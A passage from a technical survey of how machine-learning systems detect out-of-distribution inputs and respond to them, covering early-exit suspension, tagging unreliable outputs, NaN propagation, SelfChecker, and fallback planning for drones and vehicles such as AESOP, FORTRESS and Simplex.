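*MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) describes a network with five exits and an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector at each. Before running the network, the system compresses the picture and uses the compressed size to choose an exit. Simple pictures, such as handwritten digits, compress well and use early exits, while cluttered scenes use later ones. At the chosen exit, the detector computes a score from the classifier's raw outputs and subtracts the average score of proper pictures at that exit, so one threshold works for all five.

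MOOD used 22 per cent less computation than a full pass on average across ten sets of OOD images, and 71 per cent less on the simplest set. Accuracy on proper images from CIFAR-100 hardly changed, at 75.3 per cent compared with 75.4.

The size of the compressed picture determines the exit, so these savings do not show how much computation a system would save by stopping when it raises a flag. Lin and colleagues also tested each exit on its own, and those results fit the formula better. The table uses their figures for CIFAR-100 at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The last column is (1 − a)·d, the average computation saved per improper picture before accounting for the detector and its false alarms.

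| Exit | Work done by then | OOD pictures missed | Saved per improper picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 70.8% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 57.2% | 22% |
| 3 | 66% | 57.8% | 15% |
| 4 | 84% | 57.1% | 7% |
| 5 | 100% | 59.2% | 0% |

Exit 2 is the best place to stop in this network. It saves as much computation as exit 1 and misses far fewer OOD pictures, while the deeper exits detect hardly any more. But it detects only 43 per cent of them, less than half the rate assumed in the worked example. If the detector adds 1 per cent to the computation and false alarms require reruns, stopping at exit 2 saves computation only when more than 14 per cent of pictures are improper. At 30 per cent, it saves about 4 per cent of computation rather than 15.

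Lin and colleagues found that checking every exit and stopping at the first flag used 13 per cent less computation than choosing the exit by compressed size, but missed 66 per cent of OOD pictures instead of 57. A likely reason is that each extra check can flag a proper picture by mistake. Five independent checks with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent each would together flag 23 per cent of proper pictures. Bringing the total back to 5 per cent requires a stricter threshold for flagging at every exit, which lets more OOD pictures through.

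Wang and colleagues had better results with a very similar rule. They trained a separate detector for each layer and used the highest score from any layer. With ResNet-34 and CIFAR-10, this missed 20 per cent of OOD pictures on average, compared with 34 per cent for the best of four other methods. They ran every picture through the whole network, but later scores can't lower the maximum. A system using their method could therefore stop as soon as one layer's score passed the threshold and still flag the same pictures. Stopping at the first flag can evidently work if the detectors suit their layers and the designer sets the threshold for all the checks together.

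### Stopping inside a pretrained outlier detector

*When Less Compute Is More* (Zhou and Akoglu, 2026) studies three networks built only to find outliers in tables of data. Each network reads some rows of a table as unlabelled context and scores the other rows by how unusual they look. Zhou and Akoglu took scores from different layers of the networks without retraining them. Using the best layer for each table instead of the last one improved detection by 4.7 to 7.3 per cent on average across real-world tables.

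They attribute much of this gain to outliers among the context rows. Deeper layers rely more on context rows that resemble the row they are scoring, so an outlier with a close match in the context starts to look normal. When they added outliers to the context at each table's natural rate, the gain from choosing the best layer grew to between 13 and 21 per cent.

All of these gains depend on hindsight. Zhou and Akoglu found the best layer for each table by comparing every layer's scores with labels showing which rows were outliers, and a working system doesn't have those labels. No single layer is a good substitute for choosing one per table. For a network called OutFormer on a collection of 690 tables, the last layer scored 74.0 (50 is chance). The best fixed layer, itself chosen with hindsight, scored 74.6, and the best layer for each table scored 80.2.

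They therefore trained a router, a small additional network that decides when to stop and which of the layers computed so far to use. They trained it on synthetic tables with known outliers, and it needs no labels when it runs. On the same 690 tables, it raised OutFormer's score to 76.1, closing about a third of the gap to the hindsight result, and cut the total running time from 111 to 69 seconds. Across the real-world collections, with no outliers added to the context, the router achieved at most 45 per cent of the hindsight gain and a speed-up of at most 1.8 times. With added outliers, it achieved up to 59 per cent of the hindsight gain. TACTIC, one of the other networks, needed most of its layers and ran only 1.03 to 1.22 times faster. A simpler rule, which stopped the computation when predictions looked certain, used only two or three of OutFormer's layers and scored only 70.9.

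The router makes one choice for a whole table, so it can't stop work on a single suspicious row. It could still help a service that runs one of these detectors before another model. A faster detector lowers c in the cost formula, whatever the share of improper inputs.

### Batches

The formula assumes that each input runs alone, but servers often run several together as a batch, because loading a layer's weights from memory is slow and the server can load them once for the whole batch. *Apparate* (2023) explains that the inputs in a batch move through the model in lockstep and their results come out together. If the system drops one of eight pictures halfway through, it must still run every remaining layer for the other seven.

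Dropping even a large part of a batch may save little time. In *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025) timed the language model Llama-2-70B as it produced one piece of text for each request in a batch. A batch of 47 requests took 28.1 milliseconds and a batch of 16 took 25.4, so removing two thirds of the requests would save only about a tenth of the time.

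The server could skip the remaining layers if every input in the batch raised a flag, but this almost never happens. In the example with 30 per cent improper inputs, the detector flags 27.7 per cent of all inputs, so all eight inputs in a batch would raise flags about once in 29,000 batches if the inputs were independent. Stopping the batch at any single flag would be much worse, because even with only 2 per cent improper inputs it would interrupt about one batch in five, and most of the inputs in those batches would be proper.

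A scheduler can refill the places left in a batch when some inputs exit early. *Fluid Batching* (Kouris, Venieris and colleagues, 2022) pauses the batch after those inputs leave, runs new inputs up to the same point, merges them with the paused ones and continues with a fuller batch. Together with changes to the chip, this roughly halved average response times compared with earlier systems. Liu and colleagues' system holds requests that need deeper layers until several steps' worth have collected, then runs those layers once for all of them.

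A service could handle improper inputs in the same way. It would run the first part of the network on each new batch, drop the flagged inputs and hold the rest until they filled a batch for the second part. In the 30 per cent example, seven batches in the first part would leave enough inputs for about five in the second. Holding inputs uses memory and delays their results, so this suits a busy service better than a quiet one. On a shared chip, a picture meant for another customer's network can't fill an empty place in the batch because it needs different weights.

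### Checking flags after a stop

An abandoned run leaves no output, so it is hard to check whether the flag was right. In the example with 2 per cent improper inputs, about 35 of every 100 flags are false alarms. If the application discards those inputs, its developers won't learn that the network would have answered them correctly, and they can't tell whether the false-alarm rate is rising.

Saving flagged inputs, where privacy rules allow, lets developers run them again later. Huang and colleagues also describe a record of each layer's mean and standard deviation, which engineers can compare with the reference values to find where the activations start to differ. This record takes little space but ends at the layer where the run stopped.

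The system can also let a random sample of flagged inputs finish. If 30 per cent of inputs are improper, completing one flagged run in 20 would use 0.8 per cent of a full pass per input, a small part of the 15 per cent saving. Someone still has to check which of the sampled inputs were proper. The developers also need a sample of unflagged inputs to find improper ones that the system missed.

### Attacks that waste computation

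Suspending the computation makes it harder for an attacker to overload a service by sending large numbers of useless inputs. With the detector from the worked example, an improper input uses on average 0.47 of the computation of a full pass, so the attacker needs about twice as many inputs to use up the same amount. Someone who knows how the detector works may be able to design inputs that it doesn't flag, and each of those takes slightly more computation than it would without a detector. In an early-exit network, an attacker can also look for inputs that never meet an exit condition and so always run to the last layer. Language models are even more vulnerable, because an attacker can ask for a very long answer in a single request.

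Limiting the computation each client may use is a better defence than limiting the number of requests, because it also covers inputs the detector misses. Before it runs the network, the system can check file size and format and look for exact copies of inputs it has just rejected, since these checks take little computation. A system that pauses runs needs to limit how many it keeps and for how long, or an attacker could fill its memory with paused runs that nobody will resume.

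### Attacks that trigger false alarms

Suspending the computation makes a denial-of-service attack possible, in which the detector flags proper inputs and honest users get no answer. An attacker might place a strange pattern in view of a shared camera or add noise to an audio channel. Someone with access to a layer's stored mean and standard deviation could change them so that the detector flags almost everything. On a moving vehicle, such an attack could be dangerous because the vehicle still has to steer after its vision network stops.

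Reruns increase the amount of the service's compute that this attack uses. In the example, a false alarm followed by a full rerun takes 1.41 times the compute of a normal pass. If the application leaves the detector on and retries three times, it uses as much compute as 1.64 normal passes and still gets no answer.

Attackers will find it harder to force a suspension if the system first checks the input with a second detector of a different kind, because they then have to trigger both. The system should suspend only the computation on the flagged input and leave the rest of the batch and the user's account alone. The reference values need the same protection as the model's weights.

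A service should change its response when flags rise suddenly. If the share of inputs it flags jumps from the usual 3 per cent to 40, it can let the runs finish and tag the outputs while an engineer investigates. But an attacker who wants to waste computation could exploit this rule by sending enough improper inputs to turn off suspension for everyone. The service can prevent this by counting flags separately for each client or camera and changing the response only where the rise occurs, while keeping its limit on computation. An attacker could also spread the inputs across many accounts, so new accounts need a low shared limit until they have a record of normal use.

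## Tagging the output as unreliable

A system that tags the output finishes the computation and marks the result as unreliable. If the detector flags the picture of a dog, the cat recogniser still returns "cat", but with a warning field. The application therefore still receives a good answer after a false alarm, but an improper input takes as much computation as any other.

A tag is part of the result and can stay with it in a database, another program or an on-screen report. A notice can contain the same information, but it is separate from the result, so the application has to match the two.

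### Tesla's rule for each type of error

Hsiong and colleagues sort the faults that their vehicle chip detects into three groups.

| Type of error | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Program error | Unrecognised instruction, illegal read or write | Stop the network, mark its result as corrupt and reload the program |
| Data error | Damaged data, failed memory request, division by zero | Let the run finish, but mark its result as tainted |
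| Timeout | Part of the chip stays inactive, or a layer takes too long | Reboot the processor |

A faulty program would spoil every later frame, and a frozen chip produces no frames, so both need an immediate repair. Damaged data may affect only one result, so the system ignores that result and moves on to the next frame. One of the patent application's claims extends this treatment to invalid input data, which could include an improper input.

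Hsiong and colleagues chose tagging for data errors because restarting the network is more disruptive than losing one result. A self-driving system may process tens or hundreds of frames a second, so in their view it can occasionally skip a frame without much effect on its driving.

### How far a car travels on skipped frames

A car moving at v metres per second travels n·v/r metres while the system skips n frames from a camera that takes r frames per second. The table uses 30 metres per second and 36 frames per second.

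| Frames skipped in a row | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 s | 0.8 m |
| 10 | 0.28 s | 8.3 m |
| 36 | 1 s | 30 m |
| 300 | 8.3 s | 250 m |

The patent application doesn't give a restart time. If a restart took half a second, the car would lose 18 frames and travel 15 metres, so skipping a single frame would be much better.

Random faults rarely come in long runs. If they tainted one frame in 10,000 independently, the system would skip a frame about every five minutes, and two in a row about once in 32 days of continuous driving. But a damaged weight stays in memory and could taint every frame until the chip reloads it. Hsiong and colleagues point out that weights are more exposed to random bit flips than camera data because they remain in memory for minutes or hours. The system should therefore reload the weights after a few tainted results in a row.

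Improper inputs can also continue for many frames. Two frames taken a thirty-sixth of a second apart look almost the same, so a detector that flags one will probably flag the next. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple detector for a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The detector learns the usual range of brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and flags any image outside one of those ranges. If a car's camera used a similar detector, a bank of fog could push the same measurement out of range in hundreds of consecutive frames. Skipping them all would leave the car without usable vision for hundreds of metres, and restarting the network wouldn't help because the fog would still be there.

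Some of the discarded answers might have been correct. Dario and colleagues measure this loss as the availability cost, the share of safe situations that a monitor wrongly rejects.

A vehicle therefore needs a limit on consecutive skipped frames. If its designers accept at most 5 metres of travel without a usable result, the limit is six frames, after which a fallback has to take over.

### Flags, traps and NaN values

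A tag is useful only while it stays with the data it describes. Designers of computer arithmetic face the same problem when a calculation fails partway through. IEEE 754, the current standard for floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractional numbers, defines five exceptions: invalid operation, division by zero, overflow, underflow and inexact result (IEEE, 2019). A program that divides zero by zero can detect the fault through a status flag, a trap or the result itself.

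A status flag is a bit that the processor sets when an exception occurs. By default, according to GNU's manual, the program then continues with a substitute value and can check the flag later. *Parallel floating point exception tracking and NaN propagation* (Fog, 2019) notes that most processors keep only one status register for each thread, or stream of instructions. If an instruction divides eight pairs of numbers at once, the flag shows that a division failed but not which one. To find out, the program would have to repeat the divisions one at a time, and programmers almost never write code for this. A count of failed inferences likewise doesn't show which inferences failed.

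A trap interrupts the program, much as suspending an inference stops the network. It then runs a handler, which can examine every variable at the moment of the fault. But frequent traps slow a program down, and a trap without a handler crashes it. According to Fog, current graphics processors, which run many neural networks, don't support the standard's traps and flags because an interruption would disrupt too much parallel work. They usually return infinity or NaN (not a number) instead.

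A quiet NaN marks a result as invalid. If zero divided by zero gives NaN, adding 5 to it gives NaN, and so does doubling that, so the program can run a long calculation and check for NaN once at the end. A single-precision NaN also has 22 spare bits, called the payload, which could hold a code for the cause. When a program adds two NaNs with different payloads, the result keeps only one payload.

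NaN replaces the result of a calculation. This loses nothing when the calculation was zero divided by zero, but an image classifier's answer of "cat" may still be correct when the picture is flagged, so replacing it could discard a correct answer. Fog also describes metadata tags, extra bits stored beside each number, which preserve both the value and the warning. The tags need space in every register, and every operation has to copy them. Ordinary memory has no room for them, so the warning is lost when the program stores the number. The Mill, a processor still under development, uses such tags and triggers a trap if a program tries to store a value marked with an error.

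### How a tag gets lost

Even NaN can disappear, usually in a comparison. Any test of whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to a number is false. *FlowFPX* (2024), a toolkit for tracing such faults, gives the example of a function that looks for the largest number in the list 1, 5, NaN, 4. The function replaces its current maximum unless the next value is less than or equal to it. NaN fails that test against 5, so NaN becomes the maximum. Then 4 fails the test against NaN and replaces it. The function returns 4 instead of 5, with no sign that the list contained a NaN.

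The same thing can happen inside a neural network. If a programmer writes a ReLU as "return x if x is greater than zero, otherwise return zero", it turns NaN into an ordinary zero. A classifier's last step also uses comparisons, to pick the class with the highest score. It returns that class's number as an integer, and integers have no code for NaN. *Floating point exception tracking and NAN propagation* (Fog, 2018) lists conversion to integers among the ways a NaN can be lost.

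A software tag is even easier to lose. Suppose the cat recogniser returns a label, a score and a tag, but the photo application's database has a column only for the label. The application stores "cat" and drops the rest, so later programs can't recover the tag, even if they all work as intended. A search for cats then finds the dog, a monthly report counts it as a cat, and a developer may use it to train the next version of the network.

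A database that stores the tag in a column needs separate values for "passed", "flagged" and "not checked". Records from before the detector existed have no tag, so a blank field could mean that the input passed or that nobody checked it. The database could also follow the Mill's approach and reject any label without one of these three values.

Software that combines many results should report how many of them are tagged, as in "40 cats, 3 of them uncertain", instead of following NaN's rule and tagging the whole summary when any one answer is tagged. With the worked example's detector and 2 per cent improper inputs, about 2.8 per cent of all answers carry a tag. Under NaN's rule, about 94 per cent of summaries of 100 photographs would then be tagged, and users would learn to ignore the warning.

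### Kinds of tag

Tags differ in how much they tell the application.

| Tag | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Cat, unreliable" | Treats borderline and extreme cases alike |
| Graded score | "Cat, anomaly score 595; usual score 175" | The application has to interpret the score |
| Tag on part of the output | "Cat on the left reliable, cat on the right unreliable" | Cannot mark an object that the network missed |
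| Alarm with an alternative | "Cat, unreliable; possibly a dog" | The alternative may be wrong too |

A yes-or-no tag is the easiest to store and act on, but it fixes one threshold for every use. With a graded score, a photo album app can accept answers that a medical application would reject. *Prophecy* (2025) compromises by using three tags. It learns rules for correct and incorrect answers at several layers of a network, then checks which rules a new input satisfies. It tags the output "correct" or "incorrect" depending on which kind of rule the input satisfies more often, and "uncertain" if there is a tie.

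The network's own confidence is a poor way to tag how reliable an output is. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, examined a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes and found that it gave more than 80 per cent confidence to 63 per cent of its wrong answers.

Tagging only the unreliable part of an output leaves the rest usable. In Fog's proposed arithmetic, an instruction that handles several numbers at once returns NaN only for the calculations that failed. In object detection, a network draws a box around each object it finds. One of Dario and colleagues' monitors examines the activations behind each box, so it could in principle tag a single doubtful one. But if the network misses a runway, there is no box to tag, so an application that has to know about missed objects also needs a tag for the whole image.

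### SelfChecker's alarm and advice

SelfChecker, a system by Xiao and colleagues, gives an alternative answer along with its alarm. It relies on the finding that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in an early layer and then changes it. In one example, a network labels a handwritten 6 as a 1, although the activations in two of its three main layers look more like those of a 6.

SelfChecker first records how each layer responds to training pictures of each class. It estimates the density of these responses, which is high where many training examples lie close together and low where there are few. For m examples xᵢ of a single activation, the estimate is

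f(x) = (1 / mh) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

where K is a bell curve and h sets its width. When a new picture arrives, each layer votes for the class whose training examples give its activations the highest density. SelfChecker then calculates

δ = (selected layers that agree with the network) / (selected layers)

and considers an alarm if δ is below 0.5. It selects the layers separately for each class by trying every combination on a set of validation pictures.

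Another group of layers then votes on an alternative answer, which Xiao and colleagues call advice. If the advice matches the network's original answer, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. This second check can also raise alarms that the first vote missed. On one set of clothing pictures, it reduced false alarms from 323 to 91, while correct alarms fell only from 402 to 376.

Across four sets of pictures and three networks, SelfChecker raised an alarm on 60.56 per cent of wrong answers and 2.04 per cent of correct ones. The pictures came from the same collections as the training data, so the figures measure how well it detects mistakes on familiar kinds of input. They don't measure how it would respond to an improper input, such as a picture of a dog given to a cat recogniser.

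The advice was much less useful than the alarm. Following it raised accuracy by an average of 0.138 percentage points on the datasets with ten classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points on the dataset with 100. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to that dataset having more classes and fewer validation images per class.

Many of the suggestions behind these small changes were wrong. On CIFAR-10, the ConvNet network labelled 80.45 per cent of 10,000 pictures correctly on its own and 80.63 per cent with SelfChecker's suggestions, a net gain of 18 pictures. SelfChecker raised about 1,210 correct alarms and 164 false ones. Following a suggestion after a false alarm always replaces a right answer with a wrong one, because the suggested label always differs from the original. If the reported accuracy comes from following the suggestions every time, about 182 of the 1,374 were right, or 13 per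 cent. An application would do better to show the alarm and ask for another picture than to substitute the suggested label.

SelfChecker also took 35 milliseconds on average to check a picture, longer than the 20 milliseconds assumed for the cat recogniser's whole run. In driving simulations with the steering network DAVE-2, it caught 99 per cent of the anomalies, but judging by the reported scores, only about a third of its alarms were correct, because anomalies were rare. It also analysed 32 frames before raising an alarm. If a car had to collect 32 new frames at the speed and frame rate used above, it would travel 27 metres before the alarm. SelfChecker gave no steering advice, since the driving data only marked situations as normal or anomalous.

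*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, a follow-up by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, replaced the layers' vote on an alternative answer with a second network. When an alarm occurs, this network generates a picture that resembles the flagged one but fits the training data better, and the original network classifies the new picture instead. This helped most against adversarial examples, pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. On tests that included such pictures, average accuracy rose from 48.7 per cent without advice to 69.6 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent for the original SelfChecker. Replacing every picture, with or without an alarm, gave only 55.3 per cent, so the alarm was useful for deciding when to replace one. The new method took between 68 and 259 milliseconds per alarm.

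Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, repeated the original alarm test on the one network that Xiao and colleagues had published. The alarm flagged 63.99 per cent of wrong answers and 2.97 per cent of correct ones, similar to the original results. They couldn't adapt the published code to return a verdict on each picture, which an application would need to tag outputs, because the code was written to calculate overall scores.

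*MCAIR* (2026) applies a similar combination to language-model agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps. It monitors an agent's internal activations and starts a correction when it detects a problem. In 735 pairs of runs with and without correction, which concentrated on failures, correction didn't increase the average running time. Unlike SelfChecker's advice, the correction changes what the agent does next, so its effect on running time varies from task to task.

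### Tagged answers that are used anyway

The main weakness of tagging is that the doubtful output remains available. A program can read it as easily as any other output, and a person may overlook the tag. Suspending the computation avoids this because it leaves no output to misuse.

Pinconschi and colleagues' results show that the effect of tagging depends greatly on what the application does with the tagged answers. Of the network's 10,000 answers, 1,955 were wrong. SelfChecker raised an alarm on 1,251 of those and on 239 correct answers. The table assumes that the application uses every untagged answer and a random share of the tagged ones.

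| Share of tagged answers used | Wrong answers among those used |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| Half | 14.4% |
| All | 19.6% |

Discarding every tagged answer more than halves the error rate but also removes 239 correct answers. If the application uses all the tagged answers, the detector has no effect on the error rate.

Tesla's design avoids this by treating the tag as an instruction to skip the result. Other applications can set a rule for each action. A photo album might show a tagged label with a question mark, because the user can easily correct it. A cat flap controlled by the same network should stay shut until it gets an untagged result, provided the cat has another way in.

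## Robots and vehicles that must keep acting

A moving machine keeps moving when a computation stops. If a drone flying at 10 metres per second loses its vision network for two seconds, it travels 20 metres without vision. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) that a robot must always choose an action, even when a monitor reports that one of its models is unreliable on the current input. Holding the last command, braking and hovering are all actions.

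The main example is a drone that delivers parcels in a city. When its vision becomes dangerously unreliable, the drone should land or continue in a safe but limited way. Landing works over an empty field, but over a busy road it would put the drone in front of traffic. A robot arm in a kitchen has a simpler option, because it can leave an unfamiliar object alone rather than risk dropping it.

A moving robot therefore needs a loop of five steps:

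1. A detector flags an unusual input or some other sign of trouble.
2. The system decides whether the flag matters for what the robot is doing.
3. If it does, a fallback takes over from the normal controller.
4. The system checks that the fallback is safe.
5. Once the trouble has passed, the normal controller takes over again.

The fourth step has to begin before the third, because a drone that searches for a landing place only after its vision has failed may not find one.

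### Why a distant bird matters less than a nearby tree

A drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar kind of bird far away is less likely to collide with it than a drone that fails to detect a nearby tree. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to decide what to do and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It travels 15 metres while deciding and 10 while braking, so it needs at least 25 metres to stop. If a tree is 20 metres ahead, the drone can't spend 1.5 seconds deciding and has to brake or swerve at once. If a bird is hovering 200 metres ahead, the drone has 17.5 seconds before it must start deciding.

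A flag on the whole image contains no distance, so the system can't use it to distinguish the bird from the tree. A flag on a single object helps only if the network found the object. Sinha and colleagues suggest also using the robot's other sensors. A depth sensor, for example, could detect something solid 20 metres ahead without recognising it as a tree.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating out-of-distribution inputs as unsafe and familiar ones as safe. An autonomous system can handle an unknown situation safely, although its developers can't guarantee this outside the conditions they designed for. High accuracy doesn't guarantee safety either, since a system that fails 1 per cent of the time can still cause serious accidents.

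### What an alert can trigger

Hodge and colleagues write that an alert can prompt a request for a human operator to intervene, or it can start a safe fallback with reduced performance. If the operating environment has changed permanently, as when a city alters a road layout, the alert can also lead developers to retrain the model and the detector. They then have to update the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Retraining can't help a drone that is already in trouble, so the first response has to be operator intervention or a fallback.

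Before deployment, developers should plan the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the underlying problem. The right response also depends on the cause. For instance, a car might slow down until the picture clears if a road sign is blurred, but it may need to respond differently to a sign it has never seen. Changes can be sudden, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, or slow, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot. A monitor that checks only single images could easily miss the slow ones.

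### AESOP: choosing among prepared fallbacks

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, which chooses among fallbacks that engineers have prepared. A language model can often determine whether an unusual scene is dangerous, but it may take seconds to answer, so AESOP uses a fast detector to detect the scene and a slower language model to choose a response.

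The fast detector turns a written description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this embedding with those from earlier, uneventful operation and flags the scene if even the most similar ones differ too much. On a computer small enough for a drone, recognising the objects and computing the embedding together took about 0.05 seconds.

A flag starts the language model, which decides whether the drone can carry on and, if not, which fallback it should use. In the simulations, the drone could land in a parking lot or an open field instead of at its destination. Before any flag, a planner allows only moves that leave at least one fallback within reach. After a flag, the planner keeps every fallback on its current list within reach until the language model answers. The drone usually slows down as a result, which gives the language model time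 to respond.

Sinha and colleagues prove that this method brings the drone to the chosen landing area within a fixed time, which was 4.1 seconds with the simulation's settings. The proof assumes that

- at least one fallback is within reach at the start,
- the planner's model of the drone's motion is correct,
- the drone can remain safely in each fallback area once it gets there,
- the language model answers before a deadline.

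The proof doesn't cover a hazard that the fast detector misses or a bad choice by the language model.

In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone using AESOP always reached the fallback area that the language model had chosen. An earlier planner that ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23 per cent of them, and one that started planning only after the system had confirmed the danger succeeded in 15 per cent. Planning for the delay greatly improved the success rate, but these figures don't measure whether the language model chose the right area.

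A separate test measured models' choices in written scenes about an air taxi. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose a fallback for 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. An aircraft that relied on it would have flown on despite about one danger in nine, however good its planner. GPT-3.5 chose a fallback for 82 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and 28 per cent of the harmless ones. Both models are now several generations old, so a current one might well choose better.

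The language models were also slow. The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for a response, but in the hardware tests GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through a scene and GPT-4 took 18.9. The simulated drone flew at about 2.5 metres per second, so it would travel about 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4 if it didn't slow down. The guarantee would fail with either model unless the designers set a later deadline, which would force the drone to fly more cautiously after each flag. For the physical drone, Sinha and colleagues measured response times over the network before setting the deadline. They don't specify what the system should do if an answer comes too late.

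False alarms also slow the drone. At the threshold used in the tests on written scenes, the fast detector flagged about 5 per cent of normal ones. At ten checks a second, and if the false alarms were independent, a drone would fly for about two seconds between them. With a 1.5-second wait after each, it would spend about two fifths of its time waiting for the language model. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so the actual share could be quite different. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the detector could learn from the language model's outputs, so that a harmless object doesn't trigger the same delay twice.

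They also demonstrated AESOP on a physical drone whose task was to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the red box, the AESOP drone landed on a blue box instead, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding area. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, but the language model correctly let the landing continue.

### FORTRESS: finding a fallback on the spot

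AESOP's fallback areas are fixed in advance, so they may be unsafe by the time the drone needs them. For example, a flat roof chosen as a landing place may have caught fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for landing places during the flight and plans a path around hazards.

Engineers give the system only a general strategy, such as landing on an empty, flat roof. From time to time during normal flight, the system uses a model that handles both images and text to mark suitable roofs in the camera picture, then converts the marks into positions in space and stores them. It also uses a language model to list things that could go wrong nearby, such as being near a person or in high heat.

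FORTRESS then needs a quick way to tell whether a place matches one of these hazards. It measures the distance d between the embedding of a description of the place and the embedding of the hazard. For each hazard it sets a threshold Δ from descriptions of safe places, so that nearly all of them lie at least Δ away. The danger score of a position x is

θ(x) = Δ − d(x)

and a positive score marks the position as unsafe. In this way FORTRESS can accept a ladder but reject a person standing on one, even though its safe examples include no accidents.

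When an alarm arrives, a planner picks a roof whose location is stored and looks for a path there that keeps the highest danger score along the way as low as possible. It applies the same test to physical obstacles. If every path to that roof is unsafe, it tries another roof and then another strategy. The table gives the average times on a small computer used with a physical drone.

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
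|---|---|---|
| Find landing places | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List possible hazards | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Set the thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9 or 5.4 s, depending on the model |
| Check for hazards | After the alarm | 0.01 s |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

Preparing early removes most of the delay, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second would still cover 39 metres in the 1.3 seconds before it had a plan. Stored landing places can also go out of date, so in the simulations the drone checked for objects again as it approached and chose another roof if the first had become unsafe.

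In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a roof more than 90 per cent of the time. It failed when unsafe objects occupied every roof. Ganai and colleagues compared it with a version of AESOP that used the same stored landing places but avoided only physical collisions. That version sometimes flew close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. Another system was so cautious that it often found no path, because it kept 4 metres away from every object it recognised, dangerous or not.

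The hazard check was less consistent than the simulation results suggest. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe scenes and the accuracy on unsafe scenes. A score of 0.50 is chance. The first three rows show FORTRESS with different embedding models. In the last two, a language model judged each scene directly.

| Method | Boats (written scenes) | Cars (written scenes) | Walking robot (real data) |
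|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS, Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| FORTRESS, OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The best version of FORTRESS beat both language models, o3-mini and o4-mini, in every setting, but the best version used a different embedding model each time. A designer who chose Voyage AI for its results on boats would have done worse on the walking robot than with either language model. FORTRESS's stronger advantage is speed, since asking either language model about a scene took around three seconds.

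FORTRESS also works only with stationary goals. A car on a motorway may need to merge into a lane of moving traffic to reach safety, and Ganai and colleagues leave moving goals for future work. Engineers still have to write the strategies, and the system keeps a fixed distance from each hazard even in wind or on a slippery surface.

### Checking each command before carrying it out

AESOP and FORTRESS respond only after a detector raises an alarm. A design called Simplex checks the consequences of each command, so it can intervene even when no input looks unusual. It pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simpler safety controller, and switching logic selects which one controls the system. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compare it to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls.

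They built the design into a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, the main controller proposes a command. The system then calculates a chain of boxes covering every position the car could reach if it held that command for a short period, allowing for errors in the sensors and the car model. If a box touches a wall, an obstacle or anywhere another car could be, the safety controller takes over. The boxes are larger than necessary, so the system sometimes intervenes when the car would have been safe. If time remains, it repeats the calculation with smaller steps to reduce these false alarms.

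When no box touches an obstacle, the proposed command can't cause a collision within the period, provided several assumptions hold:

- The car's motion and all disturbances stay within the limits in the model.
- The car holds the same command throughout the period.
- Other cars keep their speed and direction.
- The system knows the positions of the track boundaries and obstacles.
- The calculation finishes on time.

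The fourth assumption matters most for improper inputs, because the check can't protect against an obstacle that the sensors miss. The third can fail whenever another driver brakes suddenly. The last isn't certain either, because the car ran on ordinary Linux, which can't guarantee that a task meets its deadline. Musau and colleagues reduced missed deadlines by estimating how long each further calculation would take and skipping any that wouldn't finish in time.

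The check also covers only a limited period. A car could be safe for the next second but already be going too fast for the bend after that. A stronger rule allows a command only if a fallback could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, apply this rule to a wheeled parcel-delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path.

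Before deployment, the designers calculate the positions and headings from which each of several safety controllers can provably bring the robot back to its path. These safe regions depend on how sharply the path bends. As it drives, the robot predicts where the next command would take it and looks up the regions for the bends ahead. It carries out the command only if the predicted position is inside the safe region of at least one safety controller. Otherwise it switches to the safety controller that most recently passed this check.

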